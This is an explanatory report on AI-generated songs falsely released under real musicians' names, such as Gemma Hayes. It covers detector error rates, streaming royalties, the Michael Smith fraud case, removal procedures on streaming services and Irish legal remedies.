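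Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when it checks every new song. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gives April 2026 figures of 75,000 AI tracks a day, or 44 per cent of uploads. Total uploads were therefore about 170,000 a day, of which about 95,000 were not AI-made. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of those would mislabel about 95 human songs every day, or nearly 35,000 a year.

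The number of false alarms depends heavily on the error rate. There would be 950 a day at 1 per cent, the upper limit IRCAM gives, but fewer than ten at 1 in 10,000, the upper limit Deezer gives. Deezer would also miss about 150 AI songs a day at its stated rate. The newer upload figures change little. If 90,000 AI tracks were exactly half the total, a 0.1 per cent rate would produce 90 false alarms.

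About 99.9 per cent of the flagged songs in this example would still be AI-made, given a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and Deezer's rate of missed songs. A positive result from a good detector would therefore have been strong evidence that *Taxi to Piccadilly* was AI-made, and positive results for all three songs would have been even stronger evidence.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the size of a listener's collection. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of streaming users believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent had at least one such track. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a person with 1,000 human-made songs would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag. False alarms could therefore account for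 some of the 57 per cent, but probably not most of it.

A low average error rate does little to help a musician whose song is wrongly flagged. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false accusation can do irreparable financial and reputational harm, and recommend that a person review the evidence before a service acts on a score. Some volunteers already do this. A man named Fulton, who runs a public database of suspected AI songs called Soulless Music, checks each submission himself after software has scanned it, according to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In*.

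### What a detector can't settle

A perfect detector would show whether a song was AI-made, but not whether Hayes had released it. If somebody had hired a singer and a band to record *Melancholy in Stereo* and put it on her page, the detector would correctly find no AI, but the song would still be a fake. The detector would presumably have found no AI in the counterfeit TV Girl single of 2020 either.

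The opposite mistake would affect musicians who use AI in their own work. Hayes has not said she does, but if she sang over an AI-generated backing track and released the song herself, a detector like the one Rigaud and colleagues tested would almost certainly flag it. A service that removed every flagged song as an impersonation would then take down a genuine Gemma Hayes release.

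## Who earns money from such songs, and why choose a musician like Hayes?

Most of the money from a fake song goes to whoever controls the distributor account that uploaded it. In the Hayes case that was probably very little, because a few thousand plays earn a few tens of dollars. Impersonating musicians on their profiles pays only if somebody does it to many musicians or uses bots to add plays. There are plenty of documented fakes of stars, although Hayes thinks fraudsters avoid major artists.

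### How a stream becomes money

Streaming services usually have no fixed price for a play. They set aside part of their revenue for royalties and divide it according to what people listened to. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), an indictment for streaming fraud, describes the American system. It has one pool of money for recordings and another for the songs themselves, meaning the tune and the words. Roughly, a track receives this much from each pool:

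pool × (plays of the track ÷ all plays on the service)

For example, if a month's recording pool holds $10 million and listeners play 3 billion tracks, each play earns a third of a cent. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that the pool is finite, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else. A play of a fake Gemma Hayes song therefore takes a tiny amount from every musician on the service.

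The service pays the recording royalty to the record company or distributor that delivered the track, and the distributor pays its customer. The name on the artist profile doesn't affect this, so money from a song on Hayes's page can go to a stranger. Maiberg, who put an AI song on the page of the band Lathe of Heaven, wrote that a scammer who does this collects any royalties from the plays.

Collecting societies gather songwriting royalties for songwriters and publishers. In the United States these include the non-profit Mechanical Licensing Collective, and Ireland and most other countries have their own. The societies match the services' play counts to the songs that writers have registered, then pay those writers. The songwriting pool is typically several times smaller than the recording pool.

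### Does the credited composer get most of the money?

The larger of the two streaming royalties goes to the holder of the distributor account, whoever is credited. The smaller goes to whoever registers the song with a collecting society, and entering a name on a distributor's form doesn't necessarily register it. The Irish Times reported that the person credited as composer and lyricist on the Hayes songs would typically receive most of the royalties for downloads, but that is doubtful, at least for streaming.

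The newspaper could still be right about the person. Someone who generated the songs, opened the account and entered their own name as composer would receive the recording money and could claim the songwriting money too. Michael Smith, the defendant in the American indictment, obtained both kinds of royalty. But someone who expects the songs to disappear within weeks may not bother to register them.

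The credit doesn't show that any money went to Indonesia either, because an uploader can type in any name. The distributor is more likely to know where any money went, since it needs payment details to send royalties. Those details can also be false, but any royalties paid must reach someone. No distributor has said publicly whom it paid for the Hayes songs, or whether it paid anyone.

### What could the three songs have earned?

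BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* values nearly five million Spotify plays of one AI-made song at $15,000 or more, about $0.003 a play. Smith boasted in February 2024 that his music had generated over 4 billion plays and $12 million across several services since 2019, which is also about $0.003 a play. Other common estimates for Spotify go up to about $0.004.

A rough calculation for the Hayes songs needs some assumptions:

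- The three songs drew 10,000 plays in total before removal. Nobody has published the real number.
- All the plays were on Spotify and earned $0.003 to $0.004 each.
- Each song had at least 1,000 plays. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks that reached this minimum in the previous 12 months.
- The distributor passed the money on and did not withhold it.

The songs would then have earned $30 to $40. The minimum could lower that total if the plays were unevenly divided. If one song had 9,000 plays and the others 500 each, only the first would qualify, earning $27 to $36. Three songs with 900 plays each would earn no recording royalties.

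The fake songs may not have reached even 10,000 plays. Listeners play Hayes's songs about 200,000 times a month on Spotify, or roughly 13,000 times in two days. The fake songs were online for at least two days. To reach 10,000 plays in two days, they would have needed about three-quarters as many plays as everything else on her page combined. At 5 per cent of her usual plays, which seems more realistic, they would have needed a month.

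The costs are low too, at a few dollars a month for a distributor account, and each upload takes a few minutes. But at $30 to $40 per musician, someone who wanted to earn $3,000 would have to put songs on 75 to 100 profiles. An AI music generator makes that feasible, but it is a lot of work if the services remove many of the songs before they earn anything.

Dougie Brown of UK Music, which represents the British music industry, said in Cebu Daily News that revenues are generally low but add up when bots multiply the plays tenfold. In the Hayes example, that would mean 100,000 plays and $300 to $400. *AI Bots Stole My Music* (Lyman-Schmidt, 2026) describes how a little-known Philadelphia band's recordings drew close to 50,000 plays each after somebody reissued them under an invented name. At the same rates, each recording would have earned $150 to $200.

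Somebody who wants a large sum might do better to alter a real song and hope for a hit. *Run Run River*, an AI-altered version of a song by the Californian reggae band Stick Figure, went viral in April 2026 without mentioning the band. Stick Figure's team told the Los Angeles Times that they had lost around 25 million paid plays. At the rates used here, those plays would be worth $75,000 to $100,000, as much as a few thousand sets of fake Hayes songs would earn. Very few uploads do nearly that well.

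Engadget points out that a fake on a real musician's page is still likely to earn more than an ordinary AI song. An invented singer starts with no followers, and Deezer reports that most of the AI tracks it receives are never played there. The Hayes songs reached people who already liked her. The puzzled fan heard all three in full, and those plays presumably counted like any others.

Plays like that fan's are also hard for a service to reject, because software that looks for automated listeners wouldn't flag a real person who deliberately pressed play. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, argues in The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* that AI songs should earn money if people want to hear them. That rule is reasonable for AI music released under its maker's own name, but it wouldn't stop payments for a fake unless somebody identified the impersonation. Tidal set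 out a stricter policy in June 2026 of paying no royalties on fully AI-generated music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*.

Hayes probably lost little in royalties. Even if every one of the 10,000 plays had replaced a play of one of her real songs, she and her business partners would have lost the same $30 to $40 between them. The damage to her reputation could easily cost her more, for instance if a few dozen people decided not to buy tickets or her next album.

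### The Michael Smith case

The best-documented case of streaming fraud with AI music is that of Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina. He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, meaning fraud carried out through electronic communications. On 6 October, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* gives the maximum sentence as five years. *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), from the local radio station WFAE, reports that Smith must also pay back almost $8.1 million and spend two years under supervision after his release.

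According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, Smith bought email addresses in bulk from about 2017 and used them to open accounts on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music under false names. He had as many as 10,000 active accounts at times, and paid people in the United States and abroad to fill in the sign-up forms. He usually bought family plans because they cost less per listener. To pay for the accounts, he got debit cards from a financial company by pretending that the invented listeners were his employees.

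Small programs then played his songs continuously in browser tabs on rented cloud computers. Smith worked out the income in an email to himself in October 2017:

- 52 cloud accounts with 20 listening accounts each made 1,040 listeners.
- Each listener could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock, for a total of 661,440 plays.
- At an average royalty of half a cent, that came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

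Half a cent per play was optimistic, since his later boast implies a rate of $0.003. At that rate, the same plays would have earned about $720,000 a year. One of these accounts could have produced the 10,000 plays in the Hayes example in 16 days.

Smith's main difficulty was finding enough songs. Services notice when an unknown track suddenly gets a huge number of plays, so he had to spread the plays across many songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to an associate in 2019. Spreading 661,440 daily plays over 10,000 songs would give each song only about 66. He tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

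In 2018 Smith began working with the head of an AI music company, who was soon sending him thousands of songs a week. Under their contract, Smith would receive 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in return for $2,000 or 15 per cent of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The company head reminded him that the songs were not "music" but "instant music". The files had random strings of letters and numbers as names, so Smith generated song titles such as *Zygotic Washstands* and artist names such as Calm Baseball and Calorie Event.

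Smith's AI songs had 81 million plays on YouTube Music family plans in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue, prosecutors said, according to WFAE.

Some companies noticed signs of fraud. In March 2018, a distributor warned Smith about suspicious plays, and that October it told him it planned to remove his releases. He replied that there was "absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever" and asked how to appeal. In 2023, the Mechanical Licensing Collective stopped paying him, and his representatives told it that he had written all the music himself. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, six years after the first warning. The indictment put his fraudulent royalties at more than $10 million, but the repayment order covers about $8.1 million.

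Smith's method differed from what happened to Hayes. He invented his artists and used automated accounts to play their songs, taking money from all the musicians who shared the royalty pools. The fake Hayes songs used a real musician's name and reached her followers. Only three appeared under her name, far too few to hide millions of automated plays.

A person with many fake songs could combine the two methods. A few thousand automated plays might look normal on the page of a singer with 200,000 a month, but odd on the page of an unknown act such as Calm Baseball. Real musicians' pages would therefore be useful even if their fans never listened to the fakes. Nobody has shown that this happened with the Hayes songs, and the services haven't released the listening data that could show whether it did.

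### What Deezer's 85 per cent refers to

Deezer announced in April 2026 that 85 per cent of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and that it had excluded those plays from royalty payments. The figure is "up to 85%" in the notes to the announcement and "up to 70%" in an older passage on the same page. Reports often cite the 85 per cent figure as evidence that AI music is mostly a tool for fraud. The Los Angeles Times applied it to tracks instead of plays, writing that 85 per cent of the AI tracks uploaded to Deezer were fraudulent.

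The share of plays that are fraudulent can be much higher than the share of tracks with fraudulent plays, because a few tracks can account for most of the plays. Suppose a service has 100 AI tracks. Bots play one of them 850 times, people play ten others 150 times in total, and nobody plays the rest. Then 85 per cent of the plays are fraudulent, but only 1 per cent of the tracks have fraudulent plays. Deezer also concludes that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud. That may be true, but the 85 per cent figure can't establish it, since most of the tracks have no plays to examine.

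Deezer's treatment of AI music probably raises the percentage too. It leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so fewer people come across them, but bots can still go straight to a track. On a service that recommends AI songs, fraudulent plays would probably be a smaller share of the total, even with the same number of bots.

Most streaming fraud on Deezer apparently involves other music. AI tracks account for 1 to 3 per cent of all plays there, and fraudulent plays of AI tracks for 0.85 to 2.55 per cent. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reports that about 8 per cent of all plays on Deezer are fraudulent. If the figures cover the same period, fully AI-generated tracks attract between a tenth and a third of the fraudulent plays. Sony Music's Dennis Kooker suggested a similar level of fraud across the industry, 5 to 10 per cent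 of plays, but said no one knows exactly.

These figures are weak evidence about the Hayes songs because Deezer counted AI tracks of every kind, most of which presumably have invented artists and no fans. The high share of fraudulent plays still makes automated listening a serious possibility in her case, but at least some plays of the songs came from her followers.

### Do fraudsters avoid major artists?

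"They avoid major artists because they usually have the software to block this," Hayes told The Irish Times. The newspaper reported that international names such as Drake had been targeted, but that mid-tier artists were more common targets, partly because they lack the support to fight back.

There is some evidence for her explanation. Engadget also considers smaller artists more vulnerable, because famous musicians often have teams checking for fakes. Spotify has said that profiles nobody actively manages can be especially vulnerable. Hayes does have a manager, however, and he found out about the songs within about a day.

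Stars probably rely less on software than on people who notice the fakes and can get them removed quickly. Programs that look for copied recordings wouldn't catch a newly generated song. Odette Child's list of more than 300 fakes includes some of Taylor Swift, so even her representatives apparently can't keep every fake off the services.

Fraudsters have a stronger financial incentive to imitate stars than musicians like Hayes. If a fake drew 5 per cent of a musician's usual plays, it would take a month to reach 10,000 plays on Hayes's page, but about seven hours on the page of a star with 20 million plays a month. A fraudster would earn more from Hayes only if the star's team blocked the fake in advance or removed it very quickly.

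Sony Music's figures also suggest that fraudsters target popular artists. In *We will keep enforcing our artists’ rights*, Simpson names Harry Styles, Queen and Britney Spears as examples of artists people imitate. Simpson says Sony made 260,000 removal requests in the year to September 2026 and gives the earlier figure of 135,000 for the year to March, while Music Week treated both as running totals. Either way, Sony made at least 125,000 requests between April and September, or nearly 700 a day.

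Kooker, Sony's president of global digital business, calls deepfakes "demand-driven". He says the worst of them appear when an artist is promoting new music, because fans are already searching for it. Hayes doesn't fit this pattern well, since she was between albums and there was no surge in publicity to exploit. However, the two-year gap might have made a surprise release believable.

Sony's total doesn't directly contradict Hayes, however. It would include an imitation of Harry Styles on an anonymous account, even if the song never reached his artist profile. Sony also has many artists who are not stars, and the total doesn't show how the requests divide among its artists. And because Sony has people searching for fakes, it will find more of them than Hayes, who heard about hers from her manager.

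Odette Child's list is closer to the Hayes case because its songs were presented as other people's work. Besides Swift, it includes various celebrities and dead jazz musicians. Paul Bender, who compiled a list of suspect albums after finding fakes on his own band's profiles, also found many under the names of dead musicians. Cebu Daily News reported that one was the experimental Scottish musician Sophie, who died in 2021. Dead musicians cannot complain, and probably nobody checks many of their pages, so these fakes support the idea that fraudsters prefer profiles with little supervision. But both lists depend on where the compilers looked and which names they recognised.

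None of these counts shows how likely a musician at a given level of popularity is to be impersonated. Calculating that would require the number of attempted impersonations at each level, including those the services blocked, and the number of profiles at each level. If fraudsters picked names at random, most victims would be little-known musicians because there are far more of them. Mid-tier artists could therefore report most of the cases even if fraudsters weren't avoiding the stars.

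Whoever uploaded the Hayes songs may have chosen her without much thought. Making and submitting a fake takes minutes, so there is little reason to research each musician instead of working through a list of indie acts. Like thousands of other musicians, Hayes had enough followers for the songs to earn something and a style that an AI generator could roughly imitate.

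## How does a musician get fake songs removed, and how long does it take?

A musician has to report the fake songs to each streaming service separately, and can also ask the distributor that delivered them to withdraw them. Removal has taken from a few hours to more than eight weeks. Songs removed from the musician's page may still be on the service, because the services designed their ordinary reporting forms for honest mix-ups, which they usually fix by moving the song to another page.

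### What to do, in order

Hayes complained that there was no standard protocol. Each service publishes its own instructions, but the cases so far suggest a sensible order for the whole job:

1. Save the evidence before reporting anything, because the pages may disappear once a service acts. This means links to each song, album and artist page, screenshots of the covers and credits, the name of any label or provider, and the dates. With a copy of the audio, somebody could also run a detector on it later.
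2. Report the songs to every service that carries them, preferably on the same day.
3. Find out which distributor delivered the songs and ask it to withdraw them everywhere.
4. Tell listeners which titles are fake, and ask them not to play the songs out of curiosity, since each play may earn the uploader money.
5. Search for the musician's name again every week or so, in case the songs come back or new ones arrive.

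Fans can help collect evidence. In early 2026 a listener named Biff LaTourette found songs falsely credited to nine jazz musicians in one edition of Spotify's Release Radar playlist. LaTourette sent a music newsletter links to all the songs on Spotify and on the other platforms that carried them, along with the copyright notices from the album pages (The Honest Broker, *Is Spotify Enabling Massive Impersonation of Famous Jazz Musicians?*, 2026). Copyright notices are worth saving because they name whoever claims to own a recording. The same name on several fakes suggests a common source, as the label name Gupta Music did in 2024.

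The distributor can be hard to identify because the credits may name only an invented label. But the streaming service knows which company delivered the song, so the musician can ask for its name when reporting the song. This helps because a distributor can withdraw a release from every service it sent it to. Portman, in *A fake AI album released in my name*, criticised the distributor behind her fake albums for not using two-step verification, so she evidently learned something about it, but she never found out who its customer was.

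Removing a song doesn't stop the uploader from submitting another. By the time Spotify removed *Orca*, a second fake album called *Hi Ocean* had appeared under Portman's name.

### Where to report a song on each service

Spotify asks musicians to use the "content mismatch" form in Spotify for Artists to report music on the wrong artist's profile, whether it got there by mistake or on purpose. Musicians without access to Spotify for Artists need to get it first. Spotify emails the musician when it has fixed the problem, "usually within a few days". Fans can report a misplaced song to Spotify's customer service, though The Honest Broker could find no easy way to protest about one.

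Musicians can report copied voices through another Spotify form, its legal form, by choosing "Publicity / Likeness" as the type of report, according to Spotify's *Music that impersonates another artist's voice*. The claim has to come from the musician or someone acting for them, because Spotify can't tell whether a singer agreed to the use of their voice. The rule covers clones that the uploader calls an "AI version" of the singer, with exceptions for some parody. The rule doesn't fit the Hayes case well, because nobody has publicly claimed that the fake songs copied her voice. For impersonation of a name or image, Spotify refers musicians to the "Deceptive Content" section of its platform rules, which seems much closer to what happened to her.

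Musicians can't get false credits corrected by asking Spotify. Spotify's *Fixing problems with music metadata* says the company shows music according to the metadata it receives and can't change names or credits manually. The label or distributor has to send a correction. To get her name off the jazz horn credit while the song stayed up, Hayes would have needed help from the company that delivered the fake.

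Apple Music takes reports through a contact form. Apple's *FAQs* tell musicians to choose "Artist Catalog Issues" as the topic and provide four things:

- whether Apple has approved them for Apple Music for Artists, its equivalent of Spotify for Artists
- the artist's name
- links to all the artist's albums
- a link to the correct artist page

This information is suited to separating two real acts with the same name, so a musician reporting a fake should probably add a link to the fake and explain that no other artist is involved. Apple gives control of an artist page to the first artist or manager who asks for it, and tells applicants to get in touch if they haven't heard back after 10 business days, so it is better to claim the page before anything goes wrong.

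On YouTube, a musician with an Official Artist Channel can report a song in YouTube Studio, the site for managing channels. According to YouTube's *Artist Resources*, the musician opens the Content tab, clicks Releases, selects the song, goes to "Request change" and chooses "This is not my release. Remove from channel." This requires a desktop computer, because the Releases tab isn't available on phones. YouTube's *Manage releases and update your discography* says a request is marked "Under review" until YouTube has dealt with it, and then "Resolved". The page gives no usual waiting time.

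A musician's own distributor can also make these reports, even if it didn't distribute the fake. The distributor AWAL asks its customers for the artist's name, a link to the misplaced release and a link to the artist page where it wrongly appears, then contacts Spotify. AWAL's *Another artist's release is appearing on my Spotify artist page* tells customers to expect the change within five working days. AWAL offers the same help with Apple Music.

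Other services can be slower. Amuse, another distributor, says in *Release on the wrong artist page* that corrections typically take about four weeks to appear on Amazon Music. On TikTok, a musician needs a verified profile or a certified artist account to deal with misplaced songs.

### Moving a song and deleting it

A streaming service can move a fake song from a musician's profile to another page, without deleting it, by changing the artist identifier attached to the release. Apple's *Manage Your Release* explains how whoever delivered the music can do this. They open the album's metadata, add the right Artist Apple ID and delete the wrong one. The recording stays on Apple Music.

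Moving a song is the right solution for an honest mix-up, since the other musician wants it to stay available. It works badly for a fake because people can still find the song by searching for the musician's name, even though it no longer appears among the musician's real albums. The song can also stay in playlists and earn money for the uploader.

The ordinary forms mostly get a fake song moved rather than deleted. Apple says it will move the album to the correct artist page or create a new one. YouTube offers to remove the release from the musician's channel, but it may stay on YouTube. A musician who wants the song deleted should say so and explain that it is an impersonation.

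Streaming services can move fake songs to new profiles instead of removing them, as happened with four fakes credited to Paul Bender's band The Sweet Enoughs, whose real music had more than 30 million plays. In *Protect musicians from fraud*, the petition he started in September 2025, Bender wrote that the services insisted the songs were not AI-made and blamed a "mapping issue", meaning that their systems had confused two artists with the same name. They then created four new artist profiles, all called The Sweet Enoughs, to hold the songs. Those profiles still existed when he wrote the petition. A fake of the folk singer Murphy Campbell also survived on a second profile with the same name.

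Real mix-ups do happen, so a service has some reason to suspect one. Portman herself first wondered whether her page had been mixed up with that of an American country singer also called Emily Portman. When she listened to *Orca*, she realised that it wasn't the other singer either. If Spotify had moved the album to the country singer's page, the fake songs would still have been under a real artist's name.

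Spotify has since begun to put an "AI Persona" badge on some profiles whose artist appears to be an AI-generated person. When it announced the badge, Spotify said it would leave these profiles out of its recommendations by default, unless, for example, a listener follows them. This might limit the reach of fake songs on a separate page. But Spotify is starting with profiles that have reached a certain audience size, and it judges them by names and realistic images, not by how the music was made. A second Gemma Hayes page with three songs and no photograph would probably not get the badge.

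### Why a copyright complaint fits badly

Copyright protects particular recordings and compositions. If someone uploads Hayes's own recording under another name, she or her record company can point to the original. A newly generated song that is falsely credited to her may have no original to point to.

Portman wrote that she still had to complete a copyright form and specify which law the uploader had breached. Britain's Musicians' Union helped her identify the problem as "passing off", the legal term for falsely presenting something as another person's work. EU law also requires online platforms to handle notices about illegal content that doesn't infringe copyright.

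*Orca* contained a song called *Black Is the Colour*, the title of a traditional song that Portman might well have sung, but its melody and lyrics were unrelated to the traditional song's. Even if they had matched, a copyright complaint would have been difficult because nobody owns the traditional song. Portman could have claimed rights only in her own arrangement or recording.

The cover can sometimes provide a better copyright claim than the music. taz reported that the uploader of fake Tara Nome Doyle songs altered her album artwork and used photographs of her to promote them. The copyright owner of the artwork or photographs could complain about the copying. The font on *Orca* closely resembled the one on Portman's album *Coracle*, but a similar font is much weaker grounds for a complaint.

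### What Spotify promised in September 2025

In September 2025, two months after *Orca* appeared, Spotify announced a new impersonation policy. It allowed vocal impersonation only with the impersonated artist's permission. The company also promised to act against people who deliver music to another artist's profile, whether or not AI made it. It said it was testing ways for distributors to stop these uploads, and would do three things itself:

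- put more resources into handling content mismatch reports
- reduce the waiting time for a review
- let musicians report a misplaced song before its release

Spotify has kept the last of these promises. EmuBands' *Content mismatch reporting on Spotify* explains that musicians can search for upcoming releases on their own profile, select one and submit the form. Spotify then confirms by email that it has their report. This would have helped Bender. In May 2025, *Shut the door Spotify* (Sainsbury, 2025) reported that the Spotify for Artists app had already notified him of more singles coming out under his band's name, although he was still recording his next album.

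A musician can only report an upcoming song if they know about it. Spotify emailed Doyle's manager in advance, but Hayes has not mentioned receiving an email. A musician between albums also has little reason to check a list of upcoming releases every few days.

It is harder to tell whether Spotify sped up its reviews. The announcement gave no target, and Spotify doesn't appear to have published average waiting times before or after it. The technology site Gadget Hacks cites a Billboard report from March 2026 that removal could take hours, days or, in rare cases, more than a week. In late January 2026, songs that seemed to be AI-made stayed on the Canadian singer Anne Murray's profile for four days before Spotify removed them. That looks like an improvement on the weeks of frustrating correspondence Portman had described in 2025, but Murray is far more famous, and Spotify may have handled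 her case faster for that reason.

Spotify can delete music quickly. It said in the same announcement that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in the previous 12 months, or about 200,000 a day. Its own systems presumably identified most of those in bulk. Impersonation complaints take more care, since an impostor could send one too.

By March 2026, Spotify had also begun testing Artist Profile Protection, which lets artists review releases in advance, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Amid rise of AI deepfakes, Spotify to let artists vet releases* (2026). Faster reviews don't prevent new fakes, and Maiberg easily added one to a band's page that September.

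### How long has removal taken?

Few musicians have published exact dates, and several reports appeared while the songs were still online. Malay Mail's *Fraudulent AI music posing as real artists surges on Spotify* reports that removal took from 24 hours to eight weeks for Portman and Bender, depending on the service.

| Musician | What appeared | How someone noticed | How long removal took | Source |
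|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Portman, July 2025 | *Orca*, an album imitating her folk style, and later *Hi Ocean* | Fans congratulated her | Apple: within 24 hours. Spotify: weeks. YouTube: "much longer" than Apple | Portman |
| The Sweet Enoughs (Paul Bender), 2025 | Four songs, one after another | Bender saw an unfamiliar track on the band's Spotify page | More than eight weeks before the services acted; the songs then moved to new profiles | Bender, Sainsbury |
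| Anne Murray, January 2026 | Several songs | Not reported | Spotify: four days | Gadget Hacks |
| Benny Green, February 2026 | A short record presented as a collaboration with the singer Freddy Cole | Spotify recommended it to a listener, who reported it to a newsletter | Still on Spotify at least a week later | The Honest Broker |
| Tara Nome Doyle, 2026 | Songs that hardly sounded like hers | Spotify emailed her manager before the release | Not reported | taz |
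| Gemma Hayes, October 2026 | Three indie pop-rock songs | Her manager texted her | Still online after two days; no removal date published | The Irish Times |

The figures for Green and Hayes are minimums. Green, an American jazz pianist, confirmed that the record was fake. His manager tried to get it removed, and Green asked his fans for help in reaching Spotify. The record was still on Spotify a week after that appeal, and nobody reported when it came down. Spotify might have removed the Hayes songs an hour after her interview appeared, or much later.

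These cases probably make removal look slower than it usually is, because musicians whose complaints succeed quickly have little reason to call a journalist. But nobody complains about some fakes, particularly those of dead musicians. One listener's Spotify recommendations included a supposed 2026 release by the trumpeter Nat Adderley, who died in 2000. It had no trumpet on it, and the artwork showed a white trumpeter (Adderley was Black) and a bassist with three hands.

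Help from someone in the music business seems to make a difference. Portman's distributor, a friend who runs an independent record label, helped her with the complaint that Apple settled within a day. Publicity may help too. Sainsbury reported that Spotify responded after Bender raised the matter on social media, and Bender thought that public shaming and media coverage had probably sped things up. An open letter in his petition complains that the result depends heavily on the artist's standing. This is hard to prove from so few cases, but it fits what happened to Bender, Portman and Murray.

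Musicians may also give up before contacting every service. Bender told Sainsbury that getting the songs removed from less popular services such as iTunes and Tidal was more trouble than it was worth. A fake can therefore remain on a smaller service long after Spotify removes it.

### What does the delay cost?

Much of the unwanted publicity comes soon after release. Apple and Spotify had apparently alerted Hayes's followers by the time she learned of the songs, so removing them that Monday would have been too late to stop the first alerts. But Spotify normally updates its Release Radar playlists on Fridays, and the songs had appeared on a Sunday, so removing them by Thursday 29 October might have kept them out of that week's update.

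Fakes do get into recommendations. LaTourette found nine among the 65 tracks in that playlist, or almost 14 per cent. The average is probably far lower, since this was one jazz fan's playlist in one week, but each fake took a place that a real musician could have had.

Fake songs could do lasting harm to how often a musician's real songs are recommended, but nobody has published figures showing that this has happened to Hayes, Bender or anyone else. Bender's manager, Si Gould, told Sainsbury that a bad reaction to the fakes could damage the band's standing with Spotify's algorithm and cost the band significant income. This is plausible because recommendation software commonly learns from which songs people finish and which they skip. If Hayes's followers skip three dull songs under her name, the software may suggest her next real one to fewer people. Spotify could check by comparing how often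 it recommended a musician before and after a fake appeared, and doing the same for similar musicians who had none.

A service counts plays of a fake song on a musician's profile in her totals, which distorts her listening statistics, though perhaps only slightly. If the three songs had drawn 10,000 plays in a month, Hayes's usual 200,000 would have risen by 5 per cent, and a concert promoter looking at that total would have thought her slightly more popular than she was. The figures for individual songs and new releases could be more misleading, especially if the fake was her only release that year.

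Fake releases have confused and upset listeners. One of Portman's fans contacted her in distress after streaming *Orca* without knowing it was fake. Portman wrote that some people felt foolish for having believed the album was real, while others dismissed it as obviously fake. Bender's fans received notifications about new music and were disappointed four times.

It is less clear that this does lasting damage to a musician's reputation. Hayes may be right that the harm grew every day the songs stayed up, since more people would hear them. But no report shows that she or the other musicians lost ticket sales, bookings or many fans because of a fake. Portman later ran a successful Kickstarter campaign for her real album, *Dominion of Spells*, and described the public support and press attention as heartening. Her case received unusually wide coverage, however, so many listeners learned that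 *Orca* was not hers. A musician whose fake gets no news coverage has to tell listeners about it alone, and probably won't reach everyone who heard it.

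## What legal rights does a musician in Ireland have?

Hayes probably has a good claim for passing off against whoever uploaded the songs, and a less certain one for false attribution. Neither is much use until somebody identifies the uploader. It is more practical for her to send each streaming service a formal notice that the songs are unlawful, because a service that then leaves them up risks becoming liable. No report mentions legal action by Hayes. Emily Portman and Paul Bender had not taken any either when Cebu Daily News reported on their cases.

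Irish law has no general right to control the use of one's own name, face or voice, so a musician must rely on several older legal claims. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’*, a lawyer named Bourke said that none of these claims fully protects a person's voice, image and likeness. The article concerns a deepfake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, which falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn.

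### False attribution

Section 113 of Ireland's Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 (*False attribution of work*, Irish Statute Book) gives a person the right not to have a work falsely attributed to them as author, which seems to fit this situation. Anyone who makes the work available to the public infringes the right if they know, or have reason to believe, that the attribution is false. Hayes would not need to own a copyright or show that anybody had copied her.

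The right also covers performers. Section 314, *False attribution of performances* in the Irish Statute Book, applies the same rule to a recording of a performance falsely attributed to a person as its performer.

The performer's version better fits the credits on the Hayes songs, which list her as an instrumentalist and somebody else as composer and lyricist. A claim that the songs name her as author would therefore have to rely on an implied statement. The Act allows this, and many listeners would assume that a singer-songwriter wrote her own new single, but the uploader could point to the composer credit.

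The performer's right may not apply to AI music. *Rights in Performances* in the Irish Statute Book defines a performance as a live one "given by one or more individuals", and a recording as something made from it. If an AI music generator made every sound on *Taxi to Piccadilly*, there was no live performance. Hayes's case under section 314 would then be weaker than if a hired band had played the songs, and a detector result showing that the songs were AI-made could damage her claim. A court might still decide that the section is meant to prevent false claims that a performance took place. No Irish court appears to have ruled on this.

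Section 113 has a similar problem, since an AI song may not count as a "work". EU copyright law protects only an author's own intellectual creation. However, the Irish Act treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author of a computer-generated work. A&L Goodbody's *AI-generated music* (2024) points out that this could mean the person who typed the request, the company that built the generator or several others. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that the rule is generally assumed to cover works made by AI.

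The technology lawyer Barry Scannell notes in Irish Legal News' *Ireland at odds with EU on copyright and AI* that the Irish rule is untested in court and fits badly with the EU standard. A Munich court had just rejected a copyright claim over three AI-generated logos when he wrote. To use section 113, Hayes might have to argue that the fake songs qualify as works, which could help the impostor claim copyright in them. A court could avoid this by treating any piece of music as a work, whether or not copyright protects it.

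Hayes could sue the uploader, who certainly knew the attribution was false. A distributor or streaming service probably didn't know at first, but it would have "reason to believe" the attribution was false once she had told it and proved who she was. The date and wording of her first complaints are therefore important.

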